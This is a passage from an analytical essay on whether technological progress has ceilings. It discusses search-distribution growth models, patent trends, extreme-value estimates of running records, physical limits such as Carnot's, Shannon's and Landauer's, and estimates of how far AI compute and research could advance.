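| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.05%, then 0.00005% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 13%, then 7% |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 13.5 | 135 | 50%, then 50% |

The average improvement closes half the remaining gap with the uniform distribution. With the exponential, it adds 1 regardless of the current level, and with the Pareto, it adds half the current level.

If the total number of draws grows by 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years. Under the uniform distribution, each doubling halves the level's distance from 1, so growth soon becomes too small to notice. Under the exponential, each doubling adds 0.69 to the level, so the level rises in a straight line and its percentage growth falls towards zero, even though there is no ceiling. Under the Pareto, each doubling multiplies the level by 1.26, which is steady growth of 1% a year.

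The Pareto case is the semi-endogenous growth equation in another form. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the Pareto exponent is the difficulty exponent β. Kortum found that any smooth search distribution could explain a constant flow of patents from exponentially growing research effort, but that only the Pareto also turned that flow into steady exponential growth, so he assumed a Pareto distribution. Romer's older equation, in which a constant number of researchers is enough for steady exponential growth, requires a far thicker tail, with the *logarithm* of quality following a Pareto distribution. Jones offers that case as an illustration and doesn't think it realistic, partly because it would make firm sizes much more unequal than they are.

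### Combining ingredients

Jones was uneasy about having to assume a Pareto distribution. Economists usually explain Pareto distributions in city sizes or incomes as the result of growth, so it seems odd to have to start with one to get growth. His alternative draws on Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in generating possible ideas than in processing them into usable form.

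In Jones's version an idea is a recipe. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2 to the power N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and 20 make just over a million, so the two columns of expected bests in the table correspond roughly to 10 and 20 ingredients. If quality is exponentially distributed, going from 10 ingredients to 20 roughly doubles the expected quality of the best recipe, from 7.5 to 14.4, and 40 ingredients raise it to 28.3. This is because the best recipe improves with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to N. If researchers work through 1% more ingredients each year, the best recipe's quality eventually also grows by 1% a year, even without a Pareto distribution.

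The result holds for distributions with tails of middling thickness. When quality follows a normal distribution, growth settles at half the rate at which ingredients increase. The lognormal has a thicker tail, so growth accelerates without end. The Gompertz, which demographers use for human lifespans, has such a thin tail that progress is only linear, even though the number of recipes grows explosively. Combining ingredients can make up for good ideas being rare, but only if better ideas exist. Under a uniform distribution, quality stays capped. Forty ingredients would bring the best recipe to within about a trillionth of 1, and no number of ingredients would take it past 1.

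The model also requires researchers to evaluate every recipe, and moving from 40 ingredients to 41 adds more than a trillion of them. Jones replies that most combinations are easy to dismiss. When Romer presented these calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Chess grandmasters likewise find good moves among an enormous number of possible continuations. This is a reasonable account of how people search, but it is hard to reconcile with the model, in which the quality of each recipe is independent of all the others. Someone who can reject chicken ice cream without tasting it already knows something about which recipes are bad.

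### Counting patents and papers

The two versions make different predictions about patents. The number of improvements in a year is the number of new draws multiplied by the chance that each one beats all earlier ones. This equals the percentage growth in the total number of draws. Kortum's draws grow at a steady percentage rate, so the yearly number of patents should stay constant. Jones's recipes multiply much faster, so the yearly number of patents should grow exponentially, with each patent bringing a smaller percentage improvement than the last.

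Kortum had good evidence for his version. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, in 1950 and in 1985, and domestic patenting in France, Germany, Britain and the United States showed no trend between 1952 and 1990. But Jones reports that by 2019 the US Patent Office was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them to Americans. In Kortum's model, the rise in patents would have meant a roughly eightfold rise in economic growth, which didn't happen.

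Part of the disagreement is about whose patents to count. Kortum left out foreigners' patents because they mostly came from research done elsewhere, and acknowledged that including them would have produced an upward trend. Jones prefers the total, since a country grows by using ideas from anywhere. Changes in patent law also affect the counts, so Jones looked for evidence they would affect less. Between 1950 and 1990, before the surge that followed legal reforms, patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes. The number of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, and even without computers and electronics it has grown by 2% a year since 1950. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

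On balance this favours Jones's version, as he cautiously concludes, but parts of the record do not fit it. Breakthrough patents were fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, with no matching change in economic growth. Thin tails also imply that the best method and the second best become ever closer in percentage terms, so profit margins and productivity differences between firms should fade away. Jones accepts that the model needs a separate theory to explain why they persist.

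Patent counts alone can't show whether there is a ceiling. The distribution dropped out when we multiplied the number of draws by the chance of winning, so if attempts grow in the same way, the flow of patents will be the same under a uniform distribution, which has a ceiling, as under an exponential one, which doesn't. Patent counts can suggest how fast attempts are growing, but to learn about the distribution we also need a measure of how much technology improved.

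### Estimating an endpoint: the case of athletics

If the best possible result is close, the top results should crowd together beneath it. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics insurers use to price rare disasters, can estimate from that crowding a distribution's *endpoint*, the value beyond which no result is possible. Athletics is a good test case because thousands of people attempt the same task under similar rules.

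Einmahl and Magnus (2006), in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, estimated the ultimate record for 14 men's and 14 women's events. They used only the best performances, without regard to how these had developed over time, whereas most earlier predictions had extended the historical sequence of records. According to Tilburg University, where both worked, they used the personal bests of 970 runners for the men's 100 metres, ranging from 9.77 to 10.30 seconds, and put the limit at 9.29 seconds.

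The method sets a high threshold and describes the results above it with two numbers. One is a scale, a, for how spread out they are. The other is a shape, γ, for how quickly they thin out. If γ is negative the distribution ends, and it ends at:

$$\text{endpoint} = \text{threshold} + \frac{a}{|\gamma|}$$

Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, repeated the exercise with 25,244 times run by 5,618 men between 1991 and 2023. They converted the times to speeds and found γ to be about −0.20, which puts the endpoint five scale units above the threshold. They also ranked the performances from the fastest down, raised each rank to the power 0.20 and plotted speed against the result. The points lie close to a straight line, and extending it to rank zero gives 37.72 kilometres an hour, or 9.54 seconds. Their median estimate over a range of thresholds was 9.56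 seconds, with a 95% lower bound of 9.49. Usain Bolt's 2009 record is 9.58 seconds.

With far more data, the estimated limit moved from 9.29 seconds to 9.56, a shift larger than the whole improvement in the world record between the two studies. The formula may explain why such estimates can be fragile. With the same threshold and scale, a γ of −0.10 would put the endpoint ten units above the threshold instead of five, a γ of −0.02 would put it 50 units above, and a γ of zero would leave no endpoint. When γ is close to zero, a small error in estimating it therefore moves the endpoint a very long way. The version of the theory that Einmahl and He use also assumes that γ is negative, and therefore that a limit exists, so it can't be used to test whether there is one.

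The marathon prediction did worse. Einmahl and Magnus calculated that men could improve on the record, then 2:04:55, by at most 49 seconds. On 26 April 2026 Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30 (Delayed Gratification, *A matter of time*), 5 minutes 25 seconds faster than that record. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) includes him among its new world record holders. He also beat the ultimate time of 2:00:43 that Liu and Schutz predicted in 1998 by fitting a levelling curve to past performances, as quoted in Marathon Handbook's *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00*.

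Einmahl and Magnus said their limits applied "given today's knowledge, material (shoes, suits, equipment), and drugs laws". *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) cites a finding that new shoe designs have since contributed to an improvement of 2% to 3% in the best times at the major marathons, which is between two and a half and four minutes at the old record pace. The estimate described only what runners could do with the equipment of 2006. That limitation is acceptable in sports statistics, but it is a much more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the same method on research, because research itself improves the equipment.

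New records can come from more attempts or from a better distribution of results, and statisticians can sometimes separate the two effects. Athletic records keep falling even if athletes never improve, because there are more performances. *Evolution of athletic records* (2007) tested whether actual records have fallen by more than that, and found that world records had in between 20% and 50% of disciplines. *Statistics of records* shows the procedure on 22 men's events at the German championships. It uses the average and spread of the annual best results from 1973 to 1984 to predict the best result of the following 12 years, assuming nothing changed, and compares the prediction with the actual result. A similar test for technology would need data on many comparable attempts at a fixed task, including those that fell just short of the best, which patent offices and company accounts don't record.

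### Before the bend

A ceiling far above the best result would not show up even in perfect records of every attempt. Suppose the exponential distribution from the table is cut off at 30, so that no idea better than 30 exists. Without the cutoff, only about one draw in ten trillion exceeds 30, so a million draws would have about a one in ten million chance of including such an idea. The first million attempts would therefore almost certainly look identical with or without the ceiling, and no statistical method could tell the two cases apart.

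When researchers find ideas by combining ingredients, growth can end abruptly. Suppose they start with 20 ingredients, add 1% more each year and draw from this truncated distribution. Technology grows by 0.96% in the first year. After 60 years it has reached 86% of its ceiling but is still growing by 0.94% a year, so an economist looking back would see six decades of nearly constant growth. After 90 years it is growing by only 0.02%. I didn't choose these numbers to match a real economy, only to show that growth can be steady even when a limit is a few decades away.

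Most discussions of limits describe a gentler end, in which growth gradually slows along a logistic S-curve. The table shows three technologies that all start at level 1 and grow by about 2% a year. Two follow such a curve and one has no ceiling.

| Ceiling | Level after 100 years | After 200 years | After 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 35.5 | 96.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 51.8 | 749 |
| None | 7.4 | 54.6 | 2,981 |

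After a century, the three technologies are within about 6% of each other. Growth in the one with the lowest ceiling has slipped only from 1.98% a year to 1.86%, and constant growth of 1.94% would end the century at the same level. Actual growth rates vary from year to year by far more than this decline. By the time the slowdown is obvious, the technology has already covered a good part of the distance to its ceiling.

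Ord reaches a more general conclusion while studying AI that speeds up AI research. He shows that whether such a process would run away to infinity in a finite time depends on the returns to progress at every level the technology will pass through. Strong returns over one stretch can offset weak returns over another. Measurements over a finite range therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes a formula that connects the measured range to the rest. The same reasoning applies to a ceiling. Existing data couldn't distinguish between three technologies with identical research productivity up to today, even if productivity in the first then continued along the same power law, in the second fell to zero once the technology reached twice today's level, and in the third improved because someone found a new method.

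Ord still treats measured returns as limited evidence, and suggests also looking at how they change. That is a sensible thing to try here. If a ceiling K enters the growth equation through the factor 1 − A/K, the difficulty exponent that economists measure will not stay constant. It will be:

$$\beta_{\text{measured}} = \beta + \frac{A/K}{1 - A/K}$$

With β at 3, a ceiling ten times as high as today's technology raises the measured exponent only to 3.1. Existing estimates for corn alone differ by far more than 0.1, so that rise would be undetectable. A ceiling at twice today's level raises the exponent to 4, and one 10% above today's level raises it to 13, so a steep climb might give some warning of a nearby ceiling. It wouldn't be conclusive, though. The exponential distribution in the table has no ceiling, yet if researchers draw one idea at a time from it, the measured exponent rises from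 8.5 at level 7.5 to 15.4 at level 14.4.

Romer treated whether research opportunities are petering out as an empirical question. But answering it from evidence about past growth also requires a theory about levels of technology that nobody has reached.

### When the draws are not independent

All of this assumes that researchers draw techniques at random from a distribution that never changes. In Kortum's model, researchers can't choose which product to work on, and what they learn from one success doesn't help them find the next. Kortum made these assumptions for simplicity, and suggested that a more realistic model might let discoveries add to general knowledge and so shift the distribution of techniques still to be found.

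Real researchers try what looks promising first. Suppose a field has 1,000 candidate ideas. Trying them blindly would produce about 7.5 successive improvements. Researchers who could rank the candidates perfectly would try the best one first, and the remaining 999 attempts would all fail. The field would look as if it had reached its ceiling immediately, when its record actually reflects excellent judgement. With imperfect judgement the effect is milder, but improvements can still become rare faster than 1/n for reasons unrelated to how good the best idea is. Judgement can also improve along the way, which may make improvements more frequent for a time. Research productivity against cancer rose early on, which we would not expect from blind draws from a fixed distribution.

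Similar ideas also tend to have similar quality, so they are not independent draws. If a thousand variants of one engine design share a weakness, testing them all may tell engineers little about engines in general. Jones leaves the case of related draws to others, but he expects his results to hold if the similarity in quality fades quickly as ideas become less alike, because each group of related attempts then behaves like a single independent draw. If it fades slowly, the effective number of draws could be far smaller than the number of attempts, and researchers may have explored only a small part of a field that seems exhausted after a million experiments.

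The set of possible ideas also seems to change. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. Jones accounts for this by treating every new idea as a potential ingredient in later recipes. All possible technologies then exist from the start in one fixed distribution, and people reach them in a certain order. This is mathematically coherent, but it means the ideas available at any moment are not a random sample of that distribution, so their quality is a poor guide to what later ingredients will make possible.

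Young's *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* models the change more directly. Each technology in the model has a finite potential, which producers gradually use up as they gain experience, and inventing a new technology creates more room for improvement. Each technology would then have a real ceiling, which statisticians might estimate correctly with enough data, but the economy could keep advancing as long as inventors kept supplying new technologies. Ord draws a similar distinction for computing, where even an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of the best hardware that physics allows. An endpoint estimated from silicon chips would apply only to silicon, much as the 49 seconds applied only to the running shoes of 2006. Showing that no future method could do better would require a constraint that every method must obey, which a list of past successes can't supply.

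## Finding ceilings that are known from physics and mathematics

Physics and mathematics set a few numerical limits that no method can exceed. Researchers derived each one from a law of nature or a proof, without looking at how much research had gone into the field. But each limit applies to one precisely defined quantity, and people often turn out to want something slightly different.

### Heat engines

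A heat engine turns part of a flow of heat into work. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that this part has a maximum, which depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold ends, measured from absolute zero:

$$\text{efficiency} \le 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

An ideal engine can run backwards, using work to pump heat from the cold end to the hot end. If another engine were more efficient than the ideal one, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot with no outside work. That would violate the second law of thermodynamics, so no such engine can exist, whatever its fuel, materials or design.

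A modern gas turbine burns fuel at roughly 1,900 kelvin and gives off waste heat to surroundings at about 300 kelvin, which puts its efficiency ceiling at 84%. The best power stations use the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports 60.75% at a plant in Bavaria, up from 58.5% for the previous generation of turbine. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* gives the record as 64.18%, at Keadby in England in 2024. The turbine maker GE has said that a 1% gain normally takes ten years of development, but between those two records each percentage point took about four years on average.

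At these temperatures, even a perfect engine would get only 31% more work from the same heat. Hotter engines have a higher ceiling, but it never reaches 100%. The efficiency ceiling does not limit how much electricity a country can have, because the country can build more power stations. It can also use wind turbines and solar cells, which are not heat engines and have their own limits.

### Communication through noise

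Claude Shannon found a similar limit for communication in 1948. If a channel has bandwidth W and its signal is SNR times as powerful as the noise, the rate of reliable transmission R obeys:

$$R < W \log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

A channel one megahertz wide with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry at most four million bits a second. Carrying five million would require a signal 31 times as strong as the noise, and carrying eight million would require one 255 times as strong.

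Shannon also proved that codes can come as close to the limit as anyone likes, but he didn't show how to build practical ones. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes how engineers spent the next half-century looking for them. A simple signal with no error-correcting code needs about six times the power Shannon's limit requires. By 2006, researchers had simulated a code that needed less than 1% more power than the limit.

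Some coding theorists thought the field was finished. A 1971 workshop in Florida became famous for a talk remembered as "coding is dead". Costello and Forney suggest that only one approach, building codes from algebra, had reached diminishing returns. Robert Gallager had already described one of the approaches that later came closest to the limit in his doctoral thesis, but it was too complicated for the electronics of the day, and most of the field forgot it for more than 30 years. Everyone at the workshop could have calculated the ceiling, but that wouldn't have shown them which methods would reach it.

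Shannon's formula limits the data rate of a single channel, but engineers can add channels. *Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) describes a glass fibre with 19 separate cores and an estimated capacity of 25 million billion bits a second. In part of its range, the fibre carried 1,935.6 bits a second for each hertz of bandwidth. A single channel would need a signal about 10⁵⁸³ times as strong as the noise to match that.

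### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it destroys information. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives the general rule that an operation taking n equally likely states to m equally likely states releases at least kT ln(n/m) of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, so it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

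Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that standard silicon chips could become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were in 2023. In its estimate, a transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, each simple arithmetic operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and charging the wires between them takes additional energy. The uncertainty is large, since the high and low estimates for transistor switching alone differ by a factor of about 3,000.

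Some other kind of chip might get closer to Landauer's limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, assumes that an arithmetic operation must erase about ten bits. Landauer's limit would then allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, three million times the roughly 10¹³ that today's chips perform.

Even that limit doesn't apply to all computing, because a computer doesn't have to erase its intermediate results. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to convert any computation into one in which every step can be reversed. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes a test chip built on this principle, which used around 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. Its voltages have to rise and fall gradually, which makes it slow. A 30% saving is tiny beside a factor of three million,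 so for now this way around the limit is mainly of theoretical interest.

### Sorting and perfect play

Some ceilings follow from counting alone. Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. Five items can come in 120 different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can tell apart at most 64 orders, and any program will sometimes need a seventh. For n items, the worst case takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is about 18.5 million for a list of a million items. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 18.95 million, so no other comparison method could reduce the worst case by more than about 2.4%.

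The proof covers only sorting by comparison. To sort a million four-digit numbers, a program can put each in one of 10,000 numbered bins and empty the bins in order, without comparing any of the numbers.

Proofs this tight are rare, and a long failure to improve on a method does not prove that it can't be improved. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices seemed to require eight multiplications until Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven in 1969.

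Games have a ceiling at perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team completed a computer proof that checkers (draughts) ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. No future AI can beat a program that follows the proof. Programs can still differ in how often they beat opponents who make mistakes, and in how much computing they need.

### Weather beyond two weeks

The limit on weather forecasting is less certain, because it comes from models of the atmosphere rather than a proof. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

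If errors always doubled every five days, better forecasts would have a rising cost but no ceiling. Halving the errors in today's measurements would add five days to the forecast, and halving them again would add another five. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the weather grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. As measurements improve, the errors that remain are smaller and grow faster, so each halving adds less time. The butterfly effect, in its strict sense, is the limit this can put on forecasts. If the first halving added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, the total gain would stay below ten days however precise the measurements became.

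More realistic models have since moved the estimate to between 15 and a little over 20 days. Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit more directly. They used the weather that occurred in 2020 to find the starting conditions that would have made forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, most accurate. With those conditions, GraphCast kept some skill for 33 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the conditions required knowing the outcome. The same conditions helped another AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less, cutting its errors by at most 21%, so some of the improvement evidently came from correcting GraphCast's own faults.

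Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models generally lack the butterfly effect, which they attribute to training data that leave out the small, fast features where errors grow quickest. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time showed no butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while a version that moves an hour at a time showed something like the effect and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. A 33-day forecast inside a model without the butterfly effect is therefore weak evidence that the real atmosphere lacks it.

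But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also describe a supposed barrier that has since been overcome. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but today's AI models train on about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to the present one, and people mistook the limit on that method for a limit on forecasting from past records by any method. Even a firm two-week horizon would apply only to forecasts of the weather on particular days. It wouldn't prevent anyone from predicting that London will be warmer next July than next January.

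### Close limits and distant ones

The room left beneath these ceilings varies enormously:

| Quantity | Present position | Limit | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power needed to communicate through noise | Under 1% above the limit | Shannon's | Under 1% less |
| Comparisons needed to sort a million items | 18.95 million | 18.49 million | 2.4% fewer |
| Work from heat, at today's turbine temperatures | 64% | 84% | 31% more |
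| Length of useful daily forecasts | About 9 days | About 14 days, disputed | About half as long again |
| Operations per joule, standard silicon | Chips of 2023 | Ho and colleagues' estimate | About 200 times |
| Operations per joule, any chip that erases bits | About 10¹³ | About 3 × 10¹⁹ | About 3 million times |

Research spending alone does not show whether a technology is near its ceiling. Turbine makers work for years to gain a percentage point of efficiency, and chipmakers have needed ever more researchers for each doubling of transistors. Suppose that a ceiling slows progress through the factor 1 − A/K, as in the earlier growth equation. For turbines, A/K is 0.76, so the ceiling has already removed about three quarters of the growth that the same research would otherwise produce. For the energy efficiency of silicon chips, it has removed half of one per cent, so chips have become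 harder to improve for some other reason.

If progress is exponential, it can reach a ceiling far above current levels within decades. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take 21 years and a three-million-fold gain would take 58.

### Where AI could level off

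AI systems are subject to all of these limits, but progress in AI could stop well before it reaches them. Ord lists six places where it might level off:

1. Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
2. Resources. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and spreading to others is slow. If an AI that used a whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that used a single star, that higher level is a very long way off.
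3. The type of hardware, such as silicon chips.
4. The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a computer than some other method would.
5. Training data. The data that an AI could obtain may contain too little about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
6. The starting system. The first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stop the process early.

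Only a limit on intelligence itself is a ceiling that no amount of research or expansion could move. Limits on hardware, algorithms and data apply to a particular way of building AI, and someone could find another way, as communications engineers did after algebraic codes. Ord worries that people often picture an AI improving itself until it is all-knowing or perfectly rational, when it might stop much lower. AIs that started from different places might also stop at different levels.

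Forethought has tried to estimate the distance to the ceiling in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how well the software uses it. Software that needs half as much computing for the same result doubles effective compute.

Forethought estimated the ceiling for software by comparing AI training with the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. It assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take about 10²⁹ operations, each about as useful as one in a brain. AI training could then become at least 100,000 times more efficient, because the brain already is. It could also surpass the brain's efficiency, since people spend little of their lives studying and the brain evolved without deliberate design. Forethought multiplied by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ to account for this, giving a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with 10¹² as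 the midpoint.

Chips could become about 10⁶ times more energy-efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. The number of chips could also grow with the energy available to run them. Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these two increases could support about 10⁵ times as many chips. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply that by another 10⁹.

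| What improves | Total room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software only | About 10¹² times |
| Software and chip technology | About 10¹⁸ times |
| Both, plus more chips powered from Earth | About 10²³ times |
| Both, plus more chips powered by the whole Sun | About 10³² times |

Forethought calls this a rough research note, and some parts are much more certain than others. The Sun's output has been measured, but the software figure is an informed guess, not derived from a theorem, about how much better than a brain a learning system could be. Forethought also warns that progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit. Effective compute also isn't the same as ability. Ord points out that today's methods, even with unlimited computing, might not produce a system that excels at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

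### Has science already made its largest discoveries?

Some writers argue for a ceiling on discovery in general. The science journalist John Horgan did so in his 1996 book *The End of Science* and restated the case in an essay for Edge, *Why I Think Science Is Ending*. Horgan mentions several limits that scientists have found on what science can do, such as the speed of light and the unpredictability of chaotic systems, but thinks the greatest barrier to progress is past success. He argues that researchers have already mapped reality from quarks to galaxies, and that these discoveries cannot be made again. Horgan (2026) says in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* that his 1996 book was not gloomy enough.

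The argument is strong for the most basic laws of nature. If there are finitely many of them, each one found leaves fewer to find. But people have been poor judges of how many are left. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the more important fundamental laws all seemed to be known. Radioactivity, quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade. Michelson's mistake doesn't prove Horgan wrong, since a warning that was premature then could be right later. The larger difficulty is that Horgan's claim is about pure science, and people can keep getting better at using laws they already know, just as chess players still find better moves centuries after the rules were settled.

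The economist Robert Gordon makes a similar argument about inventions. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) credits the inventions of 1870 to 1900, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, with 80 years of fast productivity growth. Computers and the internet produced only a short revival, from 1996 to 2004. Gordon adds that many of the great improvements, such as moving a country's people from farms to cities, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse, about 6 miles an hour, to that of a jet, about 550. Another increase of the same proportion would mean traveling at about 50,000 miles an hour, twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

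These are good examples of ceilings, and Gordon is right that an economy can use up a particular kind of improvement. But each ceiling applies to only one measure, and nobody can list in advance the measures that later inventions will improve. In 1870, few people would have thought to count computations per second. Gordon himself expected innovation to continue at a slower pace, which is a claim about speed, not a final level.

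A more general argument establishes that ceilings exist because physical resources are finite. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can run only finitely many different programs, so for any test with a numerical score, one of them must be the best. Growth in physical quantities must also stop. At 2% a year, energy use would multiply by 10⁸⁶ in ten thousand years, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. However, this argument gives almost no indication of where the ceilings are. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs just a thousand bits long, too many for anyone to find the best by trying them all.

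The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that science advances by finding good explanations, meaning ones whose details can't be changed without spoiling them, and that people can solve the new problems each one raises. He argues that if a physical transformation were impossible no matter how much anyone knew, there would have to be a reason, and that reason would itself be a law of nature. He concludes that anything the laws of nature allow can be achieved with the right knowledge.

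Deutsch accepts limits such as Carnot's and the speed of light, because they are laws of physics. His argument is effective against the idea that people will run out of things to explain. It is much weaker as a forecast of progress, because something can be achievable in principle and still need more time or energy than anyone will ever have. An endless series of explanations doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement by any particular measure either, because the gains may shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. A civilisation would also need ever more memory to hold an ever-growing stock of knowledge, so the endless growth Deutsch describes depends on whether the universe can supply that memory.

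### Human minds and other minds

Part of Horgan's case is about the limits of people rather than of science. Natural selection shaped human brains for breeding, not for discovering deep truths. In a column for Scientific American, he quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggests that understanding some aspects of reality may require a "post-human intellect", just as apes can't grasp Euclid's geometry.

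If Rees is right, human science could stop while much remained for other minds to discover. Researchers would add less each year, and the data would look the same as if nothing were left to discover. An AI with different abilities might then carry on. Deutsch rejects the comparison with apes and argues that people are universal explainers. In his view, a person with enough time and memory could understand whatever any other mind could, just as a general-purpose computer with enough of both can run any program.

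Time and memory, however, seriously limit what a person can learn. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. If the shortest account of some discovery were 10 billion words long, nobody could read it in a lifetime, even if every sentence were easy. A faster reader with a better memory could, but no amount of speed or memory would let a reader always sort five items with six comparisons.

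## Judging whether evidence about human researchers applies to AI

Economists measured the fall in research productivity on people. Part of it may come from the ideas, and an AI would face those too. The rest may come from the researchers themselves: how long they take to train, how able the newest recruits are and how often they repeat each other's work. The growth equation has room for both if we write research effort as a number of researchers, N, times their average ability, q:

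$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\,(qN)^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

An economist who counts researchers but overlooks a fall in q will attribute the whole slowdown to the advance of A and so overestimate the difficulty exponent β. There is no reason to expect an AI's q to change as it did for people.

### Ideas that are already taken

Nobody can make the same discovery a second time, however able they are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI research. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. An AI that takes over the research can't get those gains again. If people found the easier ideas first, the AI has to start on the harder ones.

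An idea can be easy for one kind of researcher and hard for another. Suppose a field contains 1,000 ideas, and people have found the 300 that were easiest for them. An AI that finds the same ideas easy would have none of its easiest 300 left to discover, while an AI whose difficulty ranking is unrelated to ours would have about 210. Today's AIs learned from human writing, so the overlap is probably large, but they can also do calculations that no person would have the patience for. An AI might therefore make a series of easy discoveries in a field where people are struggling, then slow down as it used those up.

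### Years of study

The more people know, the more a newcomer has to learn before adding anything. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) described this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and either choice reduces what one person can do. In his data on inventors, age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all increased over time.

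Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that the age at which Nobel prizewinners and great inventors made their best-known discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century, and that they did not make up for the later start by achieving more in later life. Six years is 15% of a 40-year career. That loss alone would explain very little of the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy.

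Narrow expertise may limit researchers more than it used to. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) described a study by Hill and colleagues of how far scientists and inventors move from their previous work. The further they move, the less likely their next paper or patent is to have a large impact, and this penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s or 1990s. Some of them may have moved because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look worse than it is, but this doesn't obviously explain why the penalty has grown.

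Most of this burden would not apply to AI. If a million researchers each need an extra year of study, that takes a million researcher-years, but a longer training run costs the same whether the developer then runs one copy of the model or a million. The same model is also trained on both biochemistry and rocket science. Jones gives GNoME as an example of the wider search this allows. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, was trained on the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones.

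An AI would still have to keep up with whatever other researchers find after its training ends. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers can either advance knowledge or catch up with what others have done. In a larger community the frontier moves faster, so everyone spends more of their time catching up and progress per researcher falls, even if ideas get no harder to find. AI copies that read and write 100 times as fast as people would spend the same share of their time reading, so speed alone wouldn't solve the problem. They could avoid it if further training could give every copy what one copy had found, without each having to read it.

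*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is less optimistic about AI as a remedy for the burden. In its model, AI condenses existing knowledge and people combine the result into new ideas. People are overwhelmed if the AI passes on too much, and may miss something valuable if it passes on too little. Over a middle range, faster progress in AI makes each researcher less productive. This could well happen to scientists who rely on AI summaries. But the model assumes that only human brains can produce new ideas, and AI-written proofs have since made that hard to believe.

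### Weaker recruits

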